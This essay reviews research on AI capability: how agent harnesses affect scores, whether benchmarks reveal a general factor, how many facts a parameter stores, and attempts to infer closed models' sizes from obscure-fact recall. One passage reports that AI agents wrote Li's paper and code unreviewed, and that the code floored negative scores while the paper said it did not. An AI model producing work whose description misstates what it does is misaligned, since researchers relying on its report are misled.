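Most methods that improve a system without changing its weights need a way to tell good results from bad ones. A proof checker or software tests can do this, but no program can reliably judge whether a research question was worth asking. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

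Kelly and colleagues' main evidence is an experiment in which leading AI agents carried out open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. At the other extreme, they mention a reported formalization of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

One round of rejected papers shows a gap, but researchers would have to repeat the same test later to show that the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat theirs regularly with better models and harnesses. If the papers improve, it will be worth knowing whether the models or the harnesses were responsible.

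A small model that matches a large one on contests, where repeated attempts and checking help most, could still be well behind it on a vague request.

### Whether stronger models need less help

Defenders of raw intelligence accept that harnesses change scores, but argue that a harness only amplifies what the weights allow and that stronger models need less help from one. Changing the model while keeping the harness fixed does have large effects. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that SWE-agent with added tools solved 49.0% of a set of programming tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with Claude Opus 4.

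The survey also supports the claim that stronger models need less help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the harness, while Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The difference remains even allowing for the newer models' smaller room to improve, since the best harness had 30% fewer failures than the worst with the older model and 16% fewer with the newer ones. But these scores come from different teams, and the second range combines two models. *Beyond the Model* (2026), which compared harnesses on matched models, likewise found that elaborate ones helped weaker models more, though not smoothly across every model family.

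*Harness-Zero* (2026) gives the best evidence that a harness depends on the model's own ability. Instead of relying on a harness written in code, a model reviewed its own steps and replaced those it thought were wrong. Compared with an optimised code harness, this raised scores by 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but lowered them by 1 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 12 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The Qwen model, the weakest of the four, replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed, and these replacements did more harm than good.

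The defenders' two claims imply opposite results, however. If a harness amplifies what is in the weights, stronger models should gain more from it, as they mostly did in *Harness-Zero*, but if stronger models need less help, they should gain less. Each claim could be true of a different kind of help. A harness that makes up for a missing skill becomes redundant once the model has that skill, whereas one that provides memory or better tools might be most useful to a model that can use them well. This fits a ten-model comparison by Hu and colleagues, *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, in which the gains from a fuller harness shrank as capability rose on bug fixing but grew on open-ended work in a codebase.

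Before running the tests, Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness. Within Anthropic's family the opposite happened, and Opus gained the most from structure on the harder questions. *It's Not the Capability* (2026), based on 432 runs, also rejected the idea that sensitivity declines steadily as models get stronger. A leading chat model did best with a light harness and a leading reasoning model with a strict one.

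The most useful experiment would run many models in many harnesses, tune each combination with equal effort, and use tasks that leave room for improvement. If raw intelligence mostly determines performance, the models should rank in nearly the same order in every harness, and a weaker model should stay behind a stronger one even when each uses its best harness. If capability belongs to the combination, the order should change between harnesses by more than chance would explain, and a combination's score should not be predictable from how its model and harness perform in other combinations.

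The evidence so far varies by task. In Dan and colleagues' study, Inkling came last in all three harnesses, as defenders of raw intelligence would expect. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly models rank under different harnesses, with higher values meaning more similar rankings. The value was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, and 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing. The web browsing figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.577.

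In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models built harnesses for the small GPT-5.4-mini, and its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 48.8% to 76.3%. With the best of these harnesses, it beat the full-sized GPT-5.4 on all four. This seems to favour the system view, but the comparison did not include GPT-5.4 with a harness. If GPT-5.4 would have gained as much from one, the small model won only because GPT-5.4 didn't have one. The paper's title describes the method as transferring capability from strong models to weak ones, so some of the intelligence in the winning system may have come from the larger model that wrote its harness.

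## Whether test scores reveal one general ability, and how closely it follows size

People who think intelligence grows with size and training expect models that do well on one test to usually do well on others. If they are right, a single number should summarise much of the difference between models. Psychologists have studied such a number in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed that one underlying ability explained why children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the rest. Researchers have now applied the same methods to language models.

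### How to extract a general factor

The analysis starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per test. Each pair of tests has a correlation across the models, where 1 means that the scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 means that there is no such tendency. Once all the tests are on the same scale, the first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. This sum gives each model a general score.

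Suppose three tests all correlate with one another at 0.8. If each is scaled to have a variance of 1, the total variance is 3. The first principal component weights the tests equally and has a variance of 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, or 87% of the total. With three unrelated tests, it would still account for a third of the variance, so the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests.

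Factor analysis is a similar method that is meant to separate what the tests share from what is specific to each test. In the same example, a single factor accounts for 80% of the variance, less than the 87% above because that figure includes some of what is specific to each test. Some of the studies below use components and others use factors, so small differences between their percentages are not meaningful.

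In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in test scores, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024). The average correlation between two cognitive tests is about 0.45 to 0.50.

A large general factor doesn't prove that a single ability produces the scores. Krakauer describes an old rival explanation by the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, in which tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small skills. If two tests each draw on 100 equally important, unrelated skills and share 80 of them, they will correlate at 0.8. Three such tests would give the same 87% as before, even though none of the skills is general.

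### What leaderboards show about size

Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), summarises an early study by Burnell and colleagues (2023), who analysed 29 models with 410 million to 530 billion parameters. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The comprehension factor, which included tests of factual knowledge, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. The three factors fitted the scores poorly, as Burnell and colleagues expected with so few models.

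Larger samples came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of test results for models with downloadable weights. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) found one dominant factor, and both later studies of the leaderboard also found a large one.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance in the largest factor | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | 85% | 0.48 |
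| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | 0.54 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of what the tests share | about 0.69, using a curve |

A correlation of 0.48 means that a straight line relating ability to size would account for 23% of the variance in ability (0.48 squared), leaving most of the differences between models unexplained. Among the 25 randomly chosen models that Ilić lists, one with 34 billion parameters scored slightly below one with 1 billion, and more than two standard deviations below another with 33 billion.

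A straight line understates the relationship, however, because an extra billion parameters makes far more difference in a small model than in a large one. Ilić and Gignac found that general ability rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off until about 20 billion, and rose slowly from 30 to 80 billion. They had only ten models larger than that. Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve relating the largest factor to the logarithm of size, and it accounted for 47% of the variance in that factor.

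That still leaves about half to factors these studies didn't record, such as the amount and quality of training data. Part of the half that follows size may instead be due to training compute, since developers usually use more of it on larger models.

Kearns also tested how well size predicts scores. For each of the 19 tests, Kearns fitted a formula to the weakest 80% of models and used it to predict the scores of the rest. The average squared error was 3.56 when the formula used only parameter count and 1.47 when it used a summary of the models' scores on the other 18 tests. A model's other scores therefore predict how it will do on a new test much better than its size does.

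### Whether the general factor is only a proxy for size

Kearns nevertheless concludes that the dominant factor is a stand-in for size rather than an ability. When the analysis included parameter count and allowed for an S-shaped relationship between ability and score, it found three main factors instead of one dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of what the tests share. The first mostly covered simple tasks such as counting objects, and the second covered logic and detecting sarcasm. The third, which appeared mostly in the largest models, covered tasks that require tracking objects through a series of swaps.

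Two of Kearns's other results count against this conclusion. An analysis that kept the S-shaped relationship but left out parameter count gave nearly the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore broke up because Kearns rescaled the scores, not because the analysis included size. When Kearns subtracted the effect of size from every score, the average correlation between tests fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the level in people. So most of what makes a model good at several of these tests at once is something other than its parameter count.

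### Fluid and crystallized ability

Psychologists also look for narrower factors beneath the general one. Fluid ability is skill at solving unfamiliar problems by reasoning, and a standard test of it asks people to complete patterns of shapes. Crystallized ability is command of what a person has already learned, and vocabulary tests measure it.

This is close to Karpathy's distinction between a cognitive core and the facts it would look up. If reasoning and knowledge are separate in language models and only knowledge depends on model size, test scores should show two factors, and only the knowledge factor should rise with parameter count.

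Ilić and Gignac, by contrast, settled on a general factor and a smaller one that combined subject knowledge with reading. They had expected four factors, for fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, subject knowledge and reading, but these didn't fit the data. The smaller factor correlated with model size at only 0.11, compared with 0.54 for the general factor, which looks like the reverse of the prediction.

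The 0.11 is misleading, though, because the general factor already accounts for much of the variation in the knowledge tests, and the smaller factor captures only what is left. That remainder also rose steeply up to 10 or 15 billion parameters and then flattened, which a straight-line correlation mostly misses. Comparing the models' ranks instead of their raw numbers gives a correlation of 0.42.

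The lack of a separate fluid factor isn't strong evidence either, because the tests of fluid ability were poor. Two of the three were school mathematics. In the third, HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. In one item a dog is dodging a bath, and the right answer is that the woman gets the dog wet and it runs away again. A model might choose that answer because its training text included many similar scenes, without solving anything unfamiliar. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that these tests were acceptable at best. Grid puzzles like Chollet's would have been better, but the leaderboard had none.

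### Why a strong factor need not be intelligence

The general factor is stronger in language models than in people, partly because the tests are more precise. The median test in Ilić and Gignac's study had 300 questions, and a model doesn't get tired or lose concentration. On the shorter tests, the average correlation was 0.63 rather than 0.73, which is still higher than in people.

A bigger problem is that these samples mix very weak models with very strong ones. Suppose half the models in a sample are weak and half are strong, and that within each half no two tests correlate at all. If the strong half averages four standard deviations higher on every test, the tests will correlate at 0.8 across the whole sample. The first component of three such tests would again account for 87% of the variance, even though a strong model's score on one test would not help you predict how it compared with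 other strong models on another.

The real samples are somewhat like this. Ilić's models ranged from 1 million to 180 billion parameters, and 10 of the 25 on the published list had nearly the same very low score. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the scores on two history tests seem to form two clusters, one near chance and one far above it.

The models are also related, because nearly all learned from overlapping collections of web text and many leaderboard entries are modified versions of the same few base models. Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 entries to 591 to remove near-duplicates, and looser rules that kept 1,599 or 2,415 gave very similar results. Copies alone are therefore unlikely to have produced the factor, but these checks can't rule out an effect of shared training data.

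Laboratories also know which tests people will use to judge their models. A laboratory with a large budget can prepare a model for mathematics, programming and science tests at once, while one with a small budget may not be able to prepare well for any of them. Scores would then correlate across tests partly because budgets differ.

Ilić and Gignac ask whether their general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise gained from training. They named it "artificial general ability" to leave the question open. The same problem arises with school marks, since pupils with good tutors may do better in every subject. Separating intelligence from achievement requires tasks that the models' training did not prepare them for, as Chollet argued.

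Ilić and Gignac discuss a stricter test that the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Experts on human intelligence would write a new set of IQ tests, and the computer would take them without further programming or data. Ilić and Gignac think that language models meet this condition to some extent, because developers are not supposed to train on the tests. This argument is weak for popular tests, because their questions have been on the web for years.

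### Whether the factor weakened after 2024

Krakauer tried to remove some of the inflation that comes from mixing weak and strong models. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, of which 19 had results on all five of his main tests. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. He then fitted a trend over time to each test and kept only how far each model scored above or below it. The first component still accounted for 77%. Models that scored above the trend on one test therefore tended to do so on the others, which the general rise in scores can't explain.

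He also divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis on four tests: MMLU, the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH, and the programming test HumanEval.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
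| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that laboratories stopped training models in the same way. In 2023 they were mostly training larger models on more data, which improved all abilities together. Later they turned to mixtures of experts, long reasoning and specialised training in programming, so their models' strengths diverged.

The 64% is almost no evidence for this. With only four models, even four unrelated tests would give a first component that explains about 60% of the variance on average, because so few points often line up by chance. Krakauer notes that he could not test this period statistically. The 92%, from a period with eight models, is much stronger evidence. When he shuffled each test's scores among those eight models 10,000 times, the first component exceeded 61% in only 5% of the shuffles.

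The earlier drop, from 92% to 80%, comes from comparing eight models with seven. On five tests, the share also fell, from 92% to 77%. Krakauer considers this a real divergence between models, but the tests were also getting too easy. The average score on the five tests rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach the maximum score, their scores differ less, so luck and badly written questions account for more of the remaining differences. Correlations between tests would then fall even if ability were as general as before.

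Krakauer also suggests that a second dimension, separating deep search on hard problems from broad recall, appeared with reasoning models. But his shuffling test did not confirm a second dimension in any group of models large enough to check.

Krakauer also concludes that models gain one skill at the expense of another, because seven of the ten correlations between five tests were negative after he subtracted the general component from the scores. But that component weighted the tests almost equally, so what remains of each model's five scores has to add up to roughly zero. Five such remainders correlate at about −0.25 on average whatever the tests measure, so the subtraction alone could explain Krakauer's average of −0.24.

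MATH stayed positively correlated with the science questions of GPQA Diamond, at 0.59, and GSM8K with HumanEval, at 0.53. This pattern could reflect a difference between hard reasoning and routine procedure, but it was not very stable. When Krakauer analysed the periods separately, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third, with seven models in each.

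### Measuring abilities by what each question demands

A general factor depends on which models and tests the researchers happened to include. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, developed a method that measures each model separately. *Nature* published the work in April 2026. The method has four steps:

1. The researchers wrote 18 scales for what a question can demand, such as logical reasoning, social understanding or knowledge of natural science. Each runs from 0 to 5 or more.
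2. GPT-4o used these scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.
3. For each model and each scale, the researchers measured how the success rate falls as the demand rises. They used only questions that demand no more on any other scale.
4. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success.

Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales. It should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question requires a 4 on the second scale and the model has a 2. Adding another model to the study doesn't change these scores, but it can change every model's score on a general factor.

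Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models and found that knowledge depended mostly on size. Models trained to write out long reasoning scored higher on logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information, and these gains appeared even in a distilled model with 7 billion parameters. The reasoning models also did better at social understanding, which surprised the researchers, although that result comes from only about 300 questions. Distilling spatial reasoning into smaller models, however, worked badly.

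This is the clearest support in these studies for the idea that knowledge needs size more than reasoning does. The overall scores on all 16,108 questions make the picture less simple:

| Llama 3.1 and 3.2, without long reasoning | Correct | Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek R1 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 21.6% | 1.5 billion | 35.3% |
| 3 billion | 37.8% | 7 billion | 55.5% |
| 11 billion | 46.3% | 14 billion | 69.8% |
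| 90 billion | 64.5% | 32 billion | 74.8% |
| 405 billion | 68.3% | – | – |

The distilled model with 14 billion parameters beat the Llama model with 405 billion, so parameter count is a poor guide when training differs this much. The two families also had different pretraining, so long reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Among the distilled models, which all learned from DeepSeek R1, going from 1.5 billion parameters to 32 billion more than doubled the score. Many of the questions require knowledge, so we can't tell from these totals how much of that gain came from better reasoning.

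In both families the gains shrank as the models grew. Llama gained less than 4 points from its last increase in size, which added 315 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues found the same flattening in the abilities themselves, so it wasn't just a result of scores nearing 100%.

The method may also explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, the contradictory claims come from tests that demand very different levels of the same abilities. A model with a reasoning ability of 4 would look competent on a test of level-3 questions but not on one of level-5 questions.

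However, a model's score for one of the 18 abilities can be affected by its weakness in another. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives the example of a question that demands level 4 in mathematics and other formal sciences and level 3 in natural science. A model with an ability of 6 in formal science and 1 in natural science would probably fail for lack of natural science knowledge. The method would count this as a failure in formal science, where the model is strong, and leave the question out of its natural science score. Errors like this probably make uneven models look more even than they are.

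The post also tracked scores for 21 models over time. The best scores rose on every group of scales, mostly linearly, with no sign of a plateau. The data cover only text questions answered without tools, and include no Claude models. Progress on every scale would be expected if models had a single general ability, but also if laboratories were improving many separate abilities at the same time. In either case, a sample that mixed old and new models would show a strong general factor.

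## How many facts a parameter can store, and whether that reveals a model's size

Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. This is to be expected, because any fact that a model can't derive from others has to be stored in its parameters, and a given number of parameters can hold only so much information. If researchers knew how much one parameter holds, they could estimate how many facts fit into a small model. They could also estimate the size of a closed model like GPT-5.5 from the number of obscure facts it can reproduce.

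### Measuring a fact in bits

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Nine bits can pick out one of 2⁹ = 512 options, so if you know only that a university opened within a 500-year period, learning its founding year takes about 9 bits. A model that gives the right year a probability of only one half has still stored about 8 of the 9 bits.

Researchers measure capacity by training models on invented facts, which a model can't guess from anything else it has learned. *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known measurements. Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained several types of language model on made-up biographies. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only 1 bit after 100. Morris and colleagues used random sequences, which a model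 can predict only by memorising them, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter.

At 9 bits per fact, these figures give the following limits:

| Model size | At 1 bit per parameter | At 2 bits | At 3.6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 330 million facts | 670 million | 1.2 billion |
| 1 trillion parameters | 110 billion facts | 220 billion | 400 billion |

Real models will know far fewer facts than this, because they also need parameters for grammar, reasoning and recognising the name in the question. Even so, 670 million founding years is a lot for a model the size of VibeThinker-3B. Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that memorising all of Wikidata, a free database of facts linked to Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters. Basareh and colleagues suspect longer training would lower that estimate. Lu and colleagues made 50 to 200 passes through the data, although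 recall was still improving at up to 1,000 passes.

The limits look much tighter when compared with the amount of training text. Patel's figure of 0.07 bits per training token for Llama 3 includes every bit in the weights. At 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, the figure drops below 0.01, so the model must discard nearly all the detail in the text.

Capacity also limits how far a model can be quantized without losing facts. GLM-5's "1-bit" file averages nearly 1.9 bits per parameter, so it can't hold 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. If the original model stored close to 2 bits per parameter, the compressed one must have lost some facts.

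### Networks trained 40,000 times on each fact

Basareh and colleagues at Purdue University argue that the earlier studies underestimated capacity by training too briefly and tuning too little. They trained very small networks on facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France), but with randomly chosen answers. For each set of facts, they searched for the narrowest one-layer network that could get every answer right, where width is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token. They trained each network for up to 40,000 steps, with every step covering all the facts in the set.

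The required width grew very slowly:

width = 2.756 × ln(facts + 80.6) − 10.09

By this formula, a 64-fold increase in facts, from 780 to 49,920, raises the width from about 8.5 to 19.7. The largest set needed only 4,617 parameters in the main body of the network, or about one for every 11 facts.

Most of that apparent improvement on 2 bits per parameter comes from leaving the embedding table out of the count of 4,617 parameters. The table holds a list of learned numbers for each token, and every entity in the experiment had its own token, so the table grew with the number of facts. The largest set had 16,640 entities and 3 relations, and at a width of 19 the table adds about 316,000 parameters. Choosing one of 16,640 possible answers takes 14 bits, so the 49,920 facts contain about 700,000 bits. Dividing by all 321,000 parameters gives 2.2 bits each. Basareh and colleagues report 2.04 to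 2.19 bits per parameter for their six largest sets when they count everything, with signs that the figure was levelling off. Their experiment therefore mostly confirms Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate.

A language model can't grow its embedding table in this way, because its vocabulary is fixed and it spells out most names with several tokens. Another of the Purdue experiments suggests how much this matters. A width of 6 was enough to store 9,216 facts about 9,216 entities. When the same number of facts covered only 96 entities, linked by 96 relations, the network needed a width of 45, which increased the main body from 522 parameters to about 25,000.

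The training was also very unlike a language model's. Basareh and colleagues ran 60 trials for each of two learning-rate schedules to find the best settings, which developers can't do with a trillion-parameter model. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as earlier studies had done, the main body had to grow faster than the number of facts, and the advantage disappeared.

Most importantly, no rare fact appears 40,000 times in a web crawl. A town's founding year might be on its Wikipedia page and almost nowhere else. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored half as much when they saw each fact 100 times in training instead of 1,000, and five exposures is well below the range they tested.

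One result might carry over better. When a relation was symmetric, so that "A is B's sibling" implied "B is A's sibling", the networks needed less width for the same number of facts, apparently because they did not store some of the facts they could derive. This happened only with the full tuning.

### Estimating size from obscure facts

In April 2026, Bojie Li (not the Li who worked with Allen-Zhu), chief scientist at the start-up Pine AI, published estimates of the sizes of closed models in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. Li reasons that a model can't recall more facts than its parameters can store, so the number it recalls puts a lower limit on its size.

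Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. One question in the easiest tier is about the capital of Norway, and one in the hardest is about which country Tadekho Hill is in (Canada). Many of the hard questions are about when an obscure institution opened. Others require the model to name a computer scientist's research field, along with a paper, employer or colleague to prove that it isn't guessing.

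Li sorted the questions using six "landmark" models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question went into the tier of the smallest landmark that answered it correctly, or into a seventh tier if all six got it wrong. To exclude ambiguous questions, Li dropped those that a smaller landmark answered correctly and a larger one missed, about 15% of the total. This also removed some of the evidence against a link between size and knowledge.

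A correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, and a model's overall score was the average of its seven tier scores. Li then fitted a line to 89 models of known size, from 135 million parameters to 1.6 trillion:

score = 0.132 + 0.147 × log₁₀(billions of parameters)

The line accounted for 92% of the variation in scores. When Li left out one model at a time and estimated its size from the rest, the median error was a factor of 1.59.

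GPT-5.5 scored 0.719. Subtracting 0.132 and dividing by 0.147 gives 3.99, and 10 to that power is about 9,800 billion, or 9.8 trillion, parameters. Without rounding, Li got 9.7 trillion, with a 90% interval of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. The estimate spread quickly on social media.

The estimate is extremely sensitive to the score. Raising the score by 0.1 multiplies the estimated size by 10^(0.1 ÷ 0.147), or about 4.8, so anything that changes the score without changing the number of parameters will distort the estimate. Across 27 pairs of models with and without reasoning, reasoning raised the score by 0.022 on average, enough to make a model look 1.4 times as large. For Grok-4.20, it raised the estimate from 110 billion parameters to 540 billion. The estimate for GPT-5.5 also required extrapolation, because it was six times the size of the largest model in the fit.

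For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and active parameters for only 51%. This fits the rule of thumb that a model's capacity to store knowledge depends on its total parameters.

### The hidden floor

Two writers on the forum LessWrong, who sign as Benjamin and Lawrence, reran Li's code. In *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026), they report that the code raised a model's score on a tier to zero whenever it was negative, although the paper said it didn't.

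The floor mattered because small models tend to guess wrongly instead of refusing. According to Benjamin and Lawrence, models with under a billion parameters scored about 0.05 with the floor and −0.39 without it, while models with over 500 billion scored 0.57 with it and 0.51 without it. The floor therefore raised the low end of the fitted line and made the line much flatter. Without the floor, each tenfold increase in size adds about 0.28 to the score instead of 0.147, so an extra 0.1 in score multiplies the estimated size by 2.3 instead of 4.8.

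They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous, of which 86 were about researchers who share a name with another well-cited researcher and 45 were about places or institutions with common names. For a question about which country Cape Simpson is in, the expected answer was "Greenland", but there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. Some expected answers were doubtful. The answer key listed Dan Suciu's field as programming languages, but Suciu's most-cited work is on databases, so a model that answered "databases" lost a point.

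Removing the floor and the flagged questions changed the estimates as follows, in billions of parameters:

| Model | Published size | Li's first estimate | Benjamin and Lawrence's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B | 235 | 113 | 145 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 | 589 | 564 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 | 424 | 760 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,040 | 3,121 | 680 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 4,042 | 1,132 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 9,659 | 1,458 |
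| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 40,794 | 4,653 |

Both Gemini estimates are inflated, because an entire tier consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro got right.

Benjamin and Lawrence warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters rather than 9.7 trillion. They present the lower number as a sign that the method is unreliable, and their 90% interval runs from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion, a 32-fold range. The line also fits worse without the floor, accounting for 81.5% of the variation instead of 92%. One commenter asked why removing the floor was more correct, since any scoring rule is arbitrary and this one predicts the known sizes less well. The objection is fair, but choosing the rule with the best fit doesn't settle the matter either, because Benjamin and Lawrence got an even better fit with a wrong-answer penalty of 0.25 and found that the resulting estimates for closed models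 looked too low.

### Li's reply and the revised estimates

Li replied in the comments and agreed with most of the criticism. AI agents had produced the paper, code and website in about four days, Li said, and nobody had reviewed them before publication. Li also listed the estimates for GPT-5.5 under every combination of three penalties, with and without the floor, using either all the open models or only mixtures of experts. The estimates ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. "No single point estimate is honest", Li wrote, adding that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models.

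The revised paper drops the penalty, so a wrong answer scores the same as a refusal. Scores therefore can't be negative, and the floor has no effect. Li also repaired or replaced many of the questions. The new fit covers 93 open models, accounts for 91% of the variation, and puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of about 1.5 to 15 trillion. Li justifies the new rule on the grounds that it leaves nothing to adjust. That is sensible for a measuring instrument, but it doesn't make the rule accurate.

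The penalty can change which of two models looks larger. With no penalty, Li's estimates are 2.2 trillion parameters for GPT-4.1 and 538 billion for Claude Opus 4.7. With a penalty of 2, they are 1.3 trillion and 1.5 trillion. GPT-4.1 almost always guesses when it lacks the answer, while Claude tends to refuse. Refusals can hide much of what a model has stored. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, up from 15%. On the revised line, a gap that big corresponds to a more than twentyfold difference in size. Sonnet 4 may store fewer facts, but it's much more likely that most of the gap comes from a change in how readily it refuses.

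We can also compare these estimates with ones based on speed and price. Erdil put GPT-4o at around 200 billion parameters, about an eighth of GPT-4's size. Li's first version gave 720 billion for GPT-4o and 666 billion for GPT-4, because the two models scored almost the same. At most one method is right about the ratio between the two models, and nobody outside OpenAI can say which, because the company hasn't published either size.

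Distillation might explain part of the disagreement. A commenter on LessWrong suggested that a model distilled from a larger one could know unusually many facts for its size. Another replied that a distilled model has no more room for facts than any other model with the same number of parameters. The second commenter is right about the maximum, but the models Li used to fit the line may not have been trained long enough to reach it.

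### Estimating size from famous books

In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) gives a model fragments of texts that appear in almost every training set, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, and checks whether it predicts the next word. Using popular texts instead of rare facts is meant to solve the exposure problem. If every model has trained on the book many times, differences in how well they remember it should depend mainly on their capacity.

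The method has three steps:

1. For each text and each length of fragment, Nikolić measures how often the model's top prediction is right. A second version of each measurement subtracts the model's accuracy on obscure texts, to separate memory from general skill at prediction.
2. Principal component analysis reduces these hundreds of measurements to one score per model.
3. A curve fitted to models of known size converts the score into a parameter count.

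On 19 dense open models, the curve accounted for 95% of the variation. A separate test for which of two models is larger had a precision and recall of about 90%. Nikolić treats the results for other models as lower limits on their size, and these limits held for all 16 mixture-of-experts models in the study. This is fairly weak evidence, since a limit of one billion parameters would also have held for nearly all of them. For 21 closed models, the limits suggest that some developers have made their models much larger from one generation to the next, while others have kept theirs under a certain size.

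The method depends on size affecting memory for popular texts more than any other factor does. Nikolić acknowledges that if training length had varied widely while size stayed about the same, the score would have measured training length. This is a concern for recent models because the number of training tokens per active parameter differs more than threefold among the open models of 2026.

### Recall of rare facts stayed flat

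The finding that held up best in Li's work comes only from open models. Among 96 released between September 2023 and April 2026, newer models knew no more rare facts than older ones of the same size. At a fixed size, the score changed by −0.001 a month, with a 95% interval from −0.0031 to +0.0008.

If the densing law's doubling every 3.5 months had applied to these questions, the score would have risen by 0.0117 a month, or about 0.36 over the whole period. Benjamin and Lawrence checked this result by allowing for differences between developers and between model families, removing the reasoning versions and the landmark models, and running the analysis with and without the floor. The monthly change was never more than 0.004 in either direction, about a third of the predicted rate. The trend is more trustworthy than the size estimates because it uses only models of known size and so requires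 no extrapolation.

Li's revised paper makes the same comparison for better-known tests, using scores that developers published:

| Test | Open models | Variation that size accounts for | Change per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | 93 | 91% | +0.09 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 90% | +0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | +0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 25 | 69% | +0.82 |
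| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | +1.99 |

Scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 24 points a year without any increase in model size, while scores on SimpleQA hardly moved. The SimpleQA figures come from only ten models, but they are useful because nobody filtered those questions using Li's landmarks. The contrast supports the half of the Compression-Coverage Hypothesis about facts. It also confirms that GPQA Diamond was a poor measure of what VibeThinker-3B had failed to store.

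Two of Li's other conclusions survived the re-analysis. Recall rose steadily with the logarithm of size in every reasonable subset of the open models, and total parameters predicted it better than active ones. Benjamin and Lawrence think the gap between 79% and 51% exaggerates the advantage of total parameters, because most of the mixtures have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a measure that varies so little can't explain much of the difference in recall. Estimates of a model's size had a median error of 1.69 times for active parameters and 1.49 times for total parameters. Still, a mixture with 600 billion total parameters had about the same recall as a dense model of that size, and far better recall than a dense model with 37 billion.

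Li attributes the flat trend to the incompressibility of facts, since no improvement in training can shrink a founding year below its 9 bits. This is true, but it would force a flat trend only if models already stored as many rare facts as their parameters allow, and they probably don't. Lu and colleagues estimate that a model the size of Kimi K2.5 could hold roughly all of Wikidata, yet Kimi K2.5 failed the 241 Wikidata questions that Li placed in the two hardest tiers.

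Li's analysis suggests that recall is limited by how often the training text states each fact. Among the best-known entities in the test, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%. Every article about a famous bridge includes its name, but very few give its opening year. Relative to the prominence of the entities, models recall the founding years of academic journals unusually well and those of towns unusually badly.

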